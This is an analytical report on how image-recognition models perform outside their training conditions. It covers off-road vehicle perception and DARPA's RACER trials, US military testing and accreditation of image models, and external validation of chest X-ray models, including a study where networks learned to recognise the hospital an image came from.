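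Networks trained on city streets do badly off-road, even at recognising familiar things. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) tested Cityscapes-trained networks on Kamino, a dataset of unpaved and off-road scenes, using only the classes common to urban and off-road datasets (road, car, person and background). It reports an mIoU of 31.5 across these classes and an IoU of 3.6 for people. Cityscapes contains many people, so missing classes cannot explain that low score.

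A network with general pretraining and a few off-road examples does better. In *Few-shot Semantic Learning for Robust Multi-Biome 3D Semantic Mapping*, Atha, Lei and colleagues (2024) took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on 496 images, mostly from Californian desert, grassland and scrub. Before training on any images from the test datasets, it scored 52.9 on Yamaha, another off-road dataset, and 55.5 on RELLIS-3D, using six merged classes. Adding up to 50 newly labelled images from each dataset raised the scores to 66.6 and 67.2.

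Without local training images, the network did well on common classes but worse on rare ones. Scores for obstacles and water improved most with the new labels. Yamaha has more artificial obstacles, such as signs and metal fences, than the Californian images. The water in the Californian images was mostly creeks, streams and flooded ground, whereas the test datasets had mainly puddles. The RELLIS-3D score may be somewhat too high because the team drew its test images at random from a single campus, so some may closely resemble the 50 added for training.

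General-purpose models that need no off-road training are now catching up on a simpler task. *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning for Offroad Mapping using Multimodal LLMs* (2026) asked a model that handles both text and images to mark the drivable area or open trail. Across three datasets, including RUGD, it performed about as well as specialised networks, whose average IoU ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. But the RUGD result was the best of five attempts, and a moving vehicle has no correct labels with which to pick the best one. Marking the drivable area also doesn't show whether the rest is water, rock or tall grass. *Improving Zero-shot 3D Semantic Mapping in Offroad with Geometric Priors* (November 2026) still listed weaker off-road performance as a problem for broadly pretrained models, because most of their training images show structured scenes.

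### Why a few pixels of water matter

Networks trained on off-road images are still weak on rare classes. The table gives IoU by class for two networks, each trained and tested on the same dataset. Mortimer and colleagues tested DDRNet, and *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* reports the scores for OCRNet.

| DDRNet on GOOSE | IoU | OCRNet on RELLIS-3D | IoU |
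|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 96.6 | Background | 92.6 |
| Vegetation | 92.9 | Rough ground | 83.0 |
| Terrain | 91.3 | Smooth ground | 74.7 |
| People | 64.7 | Obstacles | 62.4 |
| Objects such as rocks and poles | 52.7 | Water and bushes | 60.4 |
| Water | 9.2 | Mud and rubble | 27.8 |

OCRNet had trouble with mud and rubble despite an overall accuracy of 87%. In the GOOSE dataset, vegetation, terrain and sky make up almost 90% of the labelled pixels, so there is very little water in the training data. Mortimer and colleagues warn that misclassifying water can lead to errors in identifying where a vehicle can drive.

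Simple geometry shows how small the dangerous area can be. On flat ground, a strip that begins at distance d₁ and ends at d₂ has a height in the image of:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × camera height × (1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

A vehicle that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from 20 miles per hour and 29 metres from 30. If its camera is 2 metres above the ground and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stream 5 metres wide across its path appears about 35 pixels high at 14 metres, but only 10 at 29 metres. In an image 1,000 pixels high, a network could label the whole stream at 29 metres as solid ground and still get 99% of the pixels right.

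Mean IoU is better than overall accuracy because it gives rare classes equal weight. But equal weight is still wrong for driving, because missing water can sink the vehicle and is far more dangerous than missing sky. With six classes, missing all of either one lowers mean IoU by at most 17 points.

Other sensors do not always help. Atha and colleagues did not use lidar to map water because of reflections, so their system depended on cameras to detect water, the class that was difficult for its network to recognise. Tall grass is a different problem because it hides rocks and logs until the vehicle is close. The vehicle would have to take long detours if it avoided all grass, but would eventually hit a log if it treated all grass as clear ground.

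### From wrong pixels to wrong driving

Atha and colleagues' off-road system projects image labels onto 3D points from lidar and stereo cameras and combines them in a map. Other software can use this map to plan a path, so the vehicle doesn't steer directly from single images. When two views of the same spot give different labels, the map keeps the one from the closer view. A mistake about a distant rock is therefore harmless if a later image corrects it before the vehicle has to turn, but it may cause a crash if the correction comes a second too late. mAP and mIoU compare predictions with the correct labels for each image, without accounting for when an error happened or whether it lay in the vehicle's path.

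*Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) counted falsely detected ditches because each one made the vehicle slow down unnecessarily. The vehicle normally drove at 7–10 metres per second, but a safe speed for crossing a ditch was about 1–3. If it slowed from 8.5 metres per second to 2 for 20 metres in every 200, its average speed would fall by about a quarter, to 6.4.

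Field tests therefore count interventions, the moments when a human operator has to take over:

mean distance between interventions = distance driven / number of interventions

This measures the combined result of recognition, mapping, planning and control. It also includes errors that no image score can measure, because a vehicle can label every pixel correctly and still choose a route with no way through. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), operators intervened when the vehicle was about to hit dangerous terrain or had committed to a dead end.

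The measure also has weaknesses. A nervous operator intervenes more often, an easy course needs fewer interventions, and driving very slowly can avoid them, so a test report should include the speed, the course and the rule for intervening. The percentage of distance driven autonomously is a poor substitute. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports that its robots covered over 80% of the distance autonomously, but a robot could do that and still need help every few minutes.

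### What RACER demonstrated

The best-documented American trials of military off-road driving come from DARPA's RACER programme, which ran from 2021 until early 2026. Earlier Pentagon systems had averaged at most 2.5 metres per second, or under 6 miles per hour, in complex terrain. In RACER's first experiment, in the Californian desert in 2022, three teams completed more than 40 runs of about two miles each at just under 20 miles per hour. According to DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), their biggest difficulty was recognising, classifying and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds. The shrinking stream calculated above is one reason to expect this.

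The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a stricter test of transfer. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the two teams had never operated in the area or received sensor data from it, and they had no practice runs. Their unoccupied vehicles completed more than 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles, covering over 150 miles at up to 30 miles per hour. DARPA reports equivalent results at night. This is much better than one would expect from HRNet's night score, but the two results are only loosely comparable because the vehicles also carried lidar, which does not need daylight.

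DARPA's account gives neither the number of failed runs nor the number of interventions, although lower intervention rates were one of the programme's goals. Even a perfect record over 150 miles would leave considerable doubt. If interventions occur at random with a mean distance M between them, the chance of having none over a distance D is:

P(no interventions) = e^(−D/M)

This falls to 5% when D is three times M. After 150 miles with no interventions, a tester could therefore be 95% confident only that the mean distance between interventions was more than 50 miles.

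The remaining doubt matters for the missions DARPA has in mind. In November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in an exercise against other troops. Stuart Young, the programme's manager, said in DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) that a robot could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. A vehicle that needed help every 50 miles on average would complete 15 kilometres without help 83% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require a mean of about 180 miles between interventions, and proving it would take about 545 miles of driving without an intervention, on terrain like that of the mission.

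In October 2025, the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade paired the programme's heavy tracked vehicle with a rocket-launched charge that clears a path through a minefield. A sergeant in the November exercise said the reconnaissance vehicles were working very well. These trials are good evidence that soldiers can use the system for realistic tasks, but DARPA published no failure rate for either exercise. The programme held its final experiment at Fort Irwin, the site of its first and third, so that experiment was a weaker test of unfamiliar terrain than the one in Texas.

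### Learning from failures in a new theatre

Civilian developers can improve a vehicle by driving the same streets repeatedly. When a test car fails, they can label the recording, retrain the model and send the car back to the same junction. In a 2020 call, DARPA estimated that the industry had needed millions of hours of driving to gather data and improve reliability. Developers of a military vehicle may have no recordings from its next theatre, and war can change terrain that has already been mapped.

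Young doubted that more data could solve this problem. Off-road conditions vary so much that "we'll never have enough," he said in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*. His example was barbed-wire fences at a site he had just visited. The programme had no class for them, and more desert images would have helped only if some contained barbed wire and somebody had labelled it.

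Images take much longer to label than to record. RACER's vehicles collect four terabytes of sensor data an hour, according to DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022). ACDC's annotators took an average of 3.3 hours to label each image, and at that rate 50 images would take one person 165 hours.

Atha and colleagues, who worked on RACER at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found a quicker way to use failures to improve their models. They selected images from moments when a person had to intervene or the vehicle had to reverse. Annotators then labelled only the pixels they were sure of, about a quarter of the total, and concentrated on rare classes and difficult areas. The team used this method to train improved models on the same day in unfamiliar places. Young likewise says that retraining now takes a day instead of weeks.

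This is a large advance, and the gain of 12 to 14 points from at most 50 images suggests that it addresses the right problem. But the vehicle must rely on the older model until someone has collected and labelled local failures, and in enemy territory those failures may lead to the loss of vehicles. Atha and colleagues' original images also included no snow, so a winter deployment would begin with no examples of the most common surface.

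### What simulated images can add

A simulator can show a network thousands of ditches, floods and wrecked vehicles without damaging anything. In its 2020 call, DARPA asked for simulated deserts, forests, foothills and coasts, with tyre ruts and trenches that appear after a map is made.

Results on ACDC allow a small comparison between training on artificial fog and training on real fog. A network trained on Cityscapes images with artificial fog scored 45.6 on ACDC's real fog, while RefineNet scored 46.4 after training only on clear images. A method that also used real foggy images from Zurich scored 51.2, and RefineNet trained on ACDC scored 65.7. Training on artificial fog that looks convincing to a person may therefore do little to improve a network's performance in real fog, although the methods differ in other ways and newer simulators are probably more realistic.

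Driving tests require even more of a simulator. A realistic picture of a bush may be enough to test whether a network recognises it, but in a driving test the bush must also bend, break or conceal a stump as a real one would. DARPA's list of things that simulators modelled poorly included soil that gives way, contact between vehicles and vegetation, and the depth and flow of water. DARPA also invited simulator developers to its field experiments so that they could compare simulated and real results. The most useful comparison would be between the number of interventions on a real course and the number on a simulated copy of it. Unless the two numbers agree on several kinds of terrain, simulated miles cannot replace the hundreds of real ones needed to establish a low intervention rate.

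## How the US military approves image models for use

The US military has no single test that every image model must pass. There is also no simple measure of failure for a detector that marks objects for an analyst, whereas DARPA could judge its off-road vehicles by how often a person had to take over. *CDAO JATIC* (2024), by Kitware, a company that writes testing software for the Pentagon, describes a fragmented system in which separate programmes develop their own tools. Since 2022, several Pentagon offices have worked on common methods. In 2026, the department's leaders began to push for much faster approval.

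### Four levels of testing

Guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2024) divides testing into four levels. The second column is based on definitions in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation for testers.

| Level | Subject of the test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The network and its data | Accuracy on chosen images, including degraded ones | Late images, mistakes by users, reactions by an opponent |
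| Systems integration | The model inside its hardware and software | Whether it runs reliably and securely with the real cameras and computers | Whether people make good decisions with it |
| Human systems integration | The system with its users | Whether people notice its errors or trust it too much | How it performs against an opponent in the field |
| Operational | Representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries | Whether a unit does its job better | Performance in conditions the test left out, or after an update |

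A detector can lose targets at every level. Suppose it finds 90% of them in the model test. Once it is installed, 5% of images arrive too late to use. Analysts wrongly dismiss 15% of its correct detections, and in the field 30% of targets are under camouflage that defeats it. If these losses are independent, the share of targets that the unit correctly reports is:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 51%

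The model test would reveal only the first of these losses. An operational test would measure their combined effect, but it might not show which part of the system to repair. It is also expensive to repeat, so it usually covers few combinations of terrain, weather and opponent.

Results at one level of testing do not reliably predict results at the next. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a model may not correlate with operational performance. Singh (2025), in *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, simulated several ways of combining a person and an AI system to avoid roadside bombs. The combined systems performed outside the range that the simpler cases suggested. Enlarging the map at the same density of bombs also changed which combinations did well. Because the people were simulated too, the study is better evidence that user tests are necessary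 than of what their results would be.

User tests also need to run at a realistic speed. In a May 2025 speech, Whitworth described an Army ambition for units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). That is one decision every 3.6 seconds for the unit as a whole.

### Testing one detector with shared tools

Most of the common software is for the first level. In November 2022 the CDAO asked companies for prototypes that could test image classifiers and object detectors (Bennet, 2022, *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*). The resulting programme, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), covers only models, partly because the same tools can then serve many missions. The CDAO wants its guidance and tools to let testers with no expertise in machine learning reach "an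 ~80-90% solution".

This example uses real tools, but the detector and its numbers are hypothetical. A contractor delivers a detector for trucks in drone images, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images, each showing one truck.

The tester would start by checking the data. OpenTeams, which documents a package of JATIC tools, describes a cleaning step that looks for duplicates and statistical outliers. If 400 of the test images are near-copies of training images, and the detector finds 98% of the trucks in those copies but 75% in the other 1,600 images, its reported recall is 79.6%. Removing the copies lowers this to 75%, which is a better estimate of recall on new images.

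Another tool, RealLabel, compares a model's detections with the labels to find possible labelling errors. It could find a truck that an annotator overlooked. It would be less likely to help where the model has learned the annotators' mistakes, because its detections would then match the labels.

The next check is coverage, or whether the images include enough examples of each condition in which the detector will be used. Three kinds of terrain, day and night, three altitude bands and four kinds of weather make 72 combinations. Even if the 1,600 remaining test images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 22 trucks. At a recall of 75%, the 95% margin of error for one combination would be about 18 percentage points. Real collections are much less even, and some combinations would probably have no images at all.

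A JATIC tool called Terminus can divide a dataset so that its subgroups are fairly represented in the training, validation and test sets. This prevents a chance imbalance from distorting the score. But it makes the test images resemble the training images, so a tester who wants to know how the detector will perform in a new region should instead test it on a region left out of the training data. The CDAO tells testers that they "will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" when dividing data, and advises them to save some of the data for later.

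After these checks, the tester measures accuracy on clean images. JATIC's libraries share a common interface, MAITE, which lets a tester swap models, datasets or metrics without rewriting the test. *Torchvision Object Detection Example* (2024), a MAITE tutorial from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, measures the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector on COCO images. It then alters the images, which is the usual way to begin a robustness test.

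### Simulated damage, attacks and drift

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) simulates the effects of weather, cameras and movement on an image. NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations* covers fog, and *Demonstrating Motion Jitter Perturbations* covers camera shake. Both examples run a detector on the original image and treat its detections as the correct answers for the altered versions.

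This method measures how stable the detector is, not how often it is right. Our detector found 1,200 of the 1,600 trucks on clear images. If it finds 1,080 of those same trucks in simulated fog, and no others, its recall relative to the clear images is 90%, but its true recall in fog is only 67.5%. If it mistakes a rock for a truck in both versions, that also counts as a success. NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* therefore distinguishes traditional mAP from relative mAP. The advantage of relative mAP is that it needs no labels, so it works on operational images that nobody has annotated.

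Either version is only as realistic as the simulation. Kitware, which develops NRTK, describes the toolkit's effects as validated for specific sensors. Simulated fog may be good enough for choosing between two detectors, as the HazyDet results suggested, but it is weaker evidence that either will reach a required recall in real fog.

An opponent may also alter images deliberately. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another part of JATIC, searches for small changes to the pixels that do the most damage. In the notation used for training, it looks for the change δ that gives:

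worst-case loss = max ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

A detector that does well against attacks that change an image by no more than a small amount, ε, has some protection against a hacker who can edit its images. Most opponents can only change the scene, for example by putting a net over a truck, which changes the image far more than a small ε allows. The tester would need pictures of real trucks under real nets to measure how well the detector finds them.

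Tools such as XAITK try to show why a detector made a decision by producing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. One way to make such a map is to cover small areas in turn and record how far the detector's confidence falls. If covering the road lowers confidence more than covering the truck, the detector may be relying on roads to identify trucks. An ordinary test set would not reveal this if nearly all its trucks were on roads.

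Once the detector is in use, the tester can compare incoming images with the training data. OpenTeams' *dataeval Shift Tutorial* describes one method, in which separate networks try to reconstruct operational images. Poor reconstructions suggest that the new images differ substantially from the training set. This can warn of input shift without the tester knowing the correct answers, but the detector may still be right about an unfamiliar image.

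### What a pass means

None of these tools has a general pass mark. The programme that buys the detector chooses the images, the metric and the minimum score, as Special Operations Command did with its 85% requirement. Two detectors that have both "passed JATIC" may therefore have been tested in very different ways.

The public examples teach people to use the software, and they are not qualification tests either. The COCO tutorial introduces the interface, and NRTK's *Evaluating Models with COCO Scoring* demonstrates the scoring on an annotated sample image from VisDrone. A detector's score on these examples would be little evidence of how well it would perform on a mission over the sea or in a desert.

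JATIC mainly makes testing cheaper and easier to repeat, which matters because developers retrain models often. It does not solve the shortage of suitable images. The CDAO named a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions among the key problems that led to the programme. It also says AI has made the question "how much test is enough?" harder to answer.

### Accreditation of satellite-image models

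NGA, the agency responsible for Maven's imagery work, has gone further towards formal approval. In late August 2024 it announced a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM (GEOINT is intelligence from images and maps). Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said a main reason was the need to identify targets reliably. He warned in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* that a mistake could require "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation".

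NGA (2024) defines accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". The agency also developed criteria for a model card, a standard document that typically records a model's purpose, training data, measured accuracy and known limits. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), the accreditation criteria cover accuracy, reliability and compliance with security rules. The public descriptions do not specify a minimum recall or precision.

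Judging the method has the practical advantage that approval could apply to each new version of a model. Whitworth described a field system, GAMBLER, that lets troops train a model for their own needs in hours or days. Such a model might be obsolete before an outside laboratory had finished testing it.

The disadvantage of accreditation is that a careful team can still produce a model that fails somewhere new. Developers could split their desert images properly between training and testing, document every step and report recall honestly, and the model might still do badly in a jungle, as Maven's did in the Philippines. Accreditation would help here only if the model card listed the conditions tested and the people choosing models for a mission read it.

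By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one used by its own part of Maven and the other built by a partner in the intelligence community. Whitworth gave no accuracy figures when he announced them. In the same speech he said that the best way to judge a year's progress was how quickly the models reached a conclusion, and he reported that their delays had fallen by 80%.

In 2026 NGA opened the scheme to industry with an accreditation campaign for computer-vision models. The campaign was due to run through 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). The agency's deputy director, Brett Markham, said it had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models itself. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that companies could submit models to a 90-day process, and that success might help them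 win contracts. NGA does not appear to have published how many companies applied, how many succeeded or how accurate their models were.

The number of failures would be especially useful to know. If 40 companies applied and 38 succeeded, accreditation would do little to distinguish a good model from an average one. ISS Tracker also reports that accredited models count as "vetted for operational use", a stronger claim than the agency's own definition supports. A buyer who relies on that description might skip testing the model in local conditions, which the accreditation did not include.

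### Operational testing and a smaller test office

US law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to establish whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. The services carry out most of these tests. For major programmes, a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the plans and reports the results to Congress. Developmental testing comes earlier and checks whether a product meets its technical specifications and contract, as the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains for the Air Force. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is a guidebook for this stage and includes frameworks from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

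In December 2024 the operational test office issued DoDM 5000.101, a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The test process was designed for equipment that stays the same afterwards, but AI models can be retrained. Maven's developers, for instance, retrained models overnight for Ukraine. If a unit tests version 12 of a detector in March and receives version 15 in June, somebody has to decide how much of the March result still applies. One option is to repeat the model tests for every version, and repeat the operational test only when the model test results or the mission change substantially.

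In a 2023 presentation on the test office's research priorities, Alexander had already identified the risk that the services would field AI before testers could define adequate tests. Qualified people were also scarce, and Jon Elliott, then head of testing at the CDAO, told DefenseScoop that "workforce is critical for this".

In May 2025, less than six months after the manual appeared, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible, since the services have their own test organisations. But the office checks systems from outside the organisations that want to field them, and half the staff cannot examine as many programmes in the same depth. The cut did not remove the legal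 duty to test major programmes.

### The push for speed in 2026

The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by law (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). The board could therefore exempt a programme from the department's own testing rules, but not from an operational test required by statute. Many image models are software updates or parts of larger systems, so the statutory requirement may cover them less fully than it covers a new aircraft.

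The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, within 30 days of their release. These models can interpret images, and the pressure to adopt them quickly may also affect how programmes treat other kinds of AI, such as specialised truck detectors, which the deadline does not directly cover. If a drone detector had to meet the deadline, completing the 152 test flights calculated earlier would require about five flights a day.

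On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and repeats the goal of deploying new models within about a month. One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not assign assurance work to an office or direct money to it.

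Officials have a serious argument for speed. In his strategy, Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect AI. If a detector would help troops find a missile launcher before it fires, each month of testing leaves them without that help, and test reports don't count the people harmed by the delay. Whitworth wanted accreditation to be "swift and repeatable" for similar reasons. Some existing caution may also be unnecessary. CNAS recommends adapting safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, because a failure endangers people differently when nobody is on board.

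Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers needed to go, but they argue that the department has not built the staff, policy and infrastructure to evaluate what it now adopts. They also argue that rushed evaluation can backfire, because operators will bypass a system if nobody has established how it fails. Operators in Somalia soon stopped using the first Maven models, which supports this argument. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, although this alone does not show that poor evaluation was the cause.

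A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let q be the chance that a new model is unfit for use, T the months that testing would take, and D the months before users would discover the problem without a test. A good model brings a benefit b each month, and an unfit one does harm h. If the test catches every unfit model, testing first is better when:

q × h × D > (1 − q) × b × T

Suppose one model in five is unfit, the test takes three months and a bad model would otherwise stay in use for a year. Testing first would then lose an average of 2.4 months of good use per model and prevent an average of 2.4 months of bad use, so it is better whenever a bad model does more harm in a month than a good one does good. A one-month test that caught as many bad models would be better whenever the monthly harm was more than a third of the monthly benefit. But if monitoring revealed a bad model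 after one month in use, the harm would have to be 12 times the benefit to justify the three-month test.

The case for fast fielding is strongest where errors do little harm and are quickly noticed, such as false alarms in a low-priority search that an analyst checks anyway. It is much weaker where a model might miss civilians near a target, because the unit may never learn of the error. A single 30-day deadline cannot suit both cases. The CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page includes questions about whether programmes have tools for continuous monitoring and clear signs for when to retire a system. A programme that lacks these has a weak case for a shorter test.

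### Reliability in the dispute with Anthropic

A public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 raised the question of who decides whether a model is reliable enough for military use. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven Smart System, though not to find objects in images. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February statement that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

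The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. But he insisted that the department must be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The two sides could therefore agree that a model was not ready for a particular weapon and still disagree about whether its supplier could forbid that use. Neither side based its public argument on an error rate from a test of such a weapon.

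On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. With more suppliers, the department is less constrained by any one company's limits. Its testers also have more models to evaluate, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the department did not expand its evaluation capacity to match.

### The British rules

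The UK's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. The rules apply across the ministry and include reliability as one of five ethical principles. Each major defence organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it applies the rules. Kane and Chaudhry find that the American memorandum lacks this clear responsibility. A British officer approving a truck detector would still need much the same evidence as an American one.

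## Chest radiographs: models tested at hospitals they were not trained on

A hospital choosing an X-ray model faces much the same problem as an officer approving a truck detector, because the model's scores usually come from images collected elsewhere. Medicine has more public evidence than defence about how models perform at new sites. Several hospitals have released large collections of chest X-rays, so researchers can train a model on one hospital's images and test it on another's, which they call external validation.

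### Five public datasets

In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released an early version of ChestX-ray14, the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *CheXpert* (2019) describes a collection from Stanford, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes one from Boston, and *PadChest* (Bustos, 2019) describes one from Spain. VinDr-CXR comes from Vietnam, according to *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which introduces a software library for such datasets.

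| Dataset | Source | Images | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | Software that reads reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | Software that reads reports; five radiologists for 500 test cases |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | Two programs that read reports |
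| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Spain, 2009–2017 | Over 160,000 | Reports, with manual review of 27% |
| VinDr-CXR | Vietnam | About 18,000 | Radiologists who looked at the images |

The four largest public chest radiography datasets each come from a single hospital or health system. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, add that MIMIC-CXR has an unusually large share of intensive-care patients. Breathing tubes and drains are common in these patients' X-rays but rare in those from an outpatient clinic.

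### Labels taken from written reports

Wang and colleagues used software to extract labels from reports radiologists had already written. Reading an X-ray takes medical training, so they could not give the labelling to online crowd workers, as was done for some satellite datasets. Two programs searched each report for disease names, and a set of grammar rules then discarded any disease the radiologist had ruled out or was unsure about. The rules had to handle phrases such as "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", where a simpler program might apply "clear of" only to the first disease.

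On 2,435 hand-annotated reports, the software had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.91. For pneumonia its precision was 0.66, so about a third of its pneumonia labels were wrong, although the sample had only 40 pneumonia reports. Later labelling software makes similar mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC-CXR report on a lymphoma patient whose doctors wanted to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found no sign of it, but the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia.

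Those scores measure how closely the software agrees with a person reading the same text, not whether the disease is visible in the image. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compared reports with fresh readings of 1,000 X-ray studies and found an F1 score of only 69% even on whether anything was abnormal. Some disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as a slightly enlarged heart that one radiologist mentioned with caveats and another ignored. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) also found significant disagreement between radiologists labelling reports and radiologists labelling images.

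Radiologists can also disagree when they look at the image itself. Five radiologists independently labelled the 500 CheXpert test cases. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), all five saw atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 32 cases and ruled it out in 200, but they disagreed about the other 268.

Changing the labels, a form of concept shift, can change which model looks best. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, collected 650 X-rays from Cambridge, England. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the images. For some diseases, the model that ranked best on one set of labels failed on the other. Fytas and colleagues compared models by AUC, so a difference in the number of positive labels cannot explain the change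 in ranking.

Image labels are fairer than report labels to a model that is not given the blood tests and other results that inform a report, but they may differ from the patient's final diagnosis. Before comparing published scores, a hospital therefore needs to know which kind of label each one is based on.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made external validation a central concern with their experiment in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The table gives the AUCs.

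| Training images | New images from the same source | The other large source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had by far the highest score, 0.931, when tested on images from both together, but it scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from comparing patients at different hospitals. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so a network that could tell the hospitals apart could raise its combined score by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher pneumonia rating, whatever the lungs looked like.

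A network trained to identify which hospital system an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied particularly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the source.

A short calculation shows how far this shortcut alone can go. Suppose a program ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and treats images from the same hospital as ties, which count as half right. Its AUC is then:

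AUC = ½ × (share of pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai + share of pneumonia-free images from the NIH)

With the two test sets combined, these shares are about 92% and 80%, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for such a program. This was higher than the AUC of either single-hospital network on new images from its own hospital, even though the program did not analyse the lungs.

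The researchers then tested this explanation by varying the prevalence of pneumonia among the patients sampled from each hospital. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall share with pneumonia at 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
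| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the network scored about as well in Indiana as in the internal test. The more the prevalence differed between the two hospitals, the higher the network's internal score. This is strong evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal scores. The evidence that it also made the network worse at other hospitals is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence intervals for the Indiana scores of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than either of the other networks. Pooling data from several hospitals may therefore improve performance at new ones, even when it makes the internal score misleading.

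The network was of little use for screening in Indiana, even with an AUC of 0.815. With the threshold set to find at least 95% of pneumonia cases there, it found 38 of the 39 but also flagged 77% of the images without pneumonia, so only 1.3% of the images it flagged were pneumonia cases.

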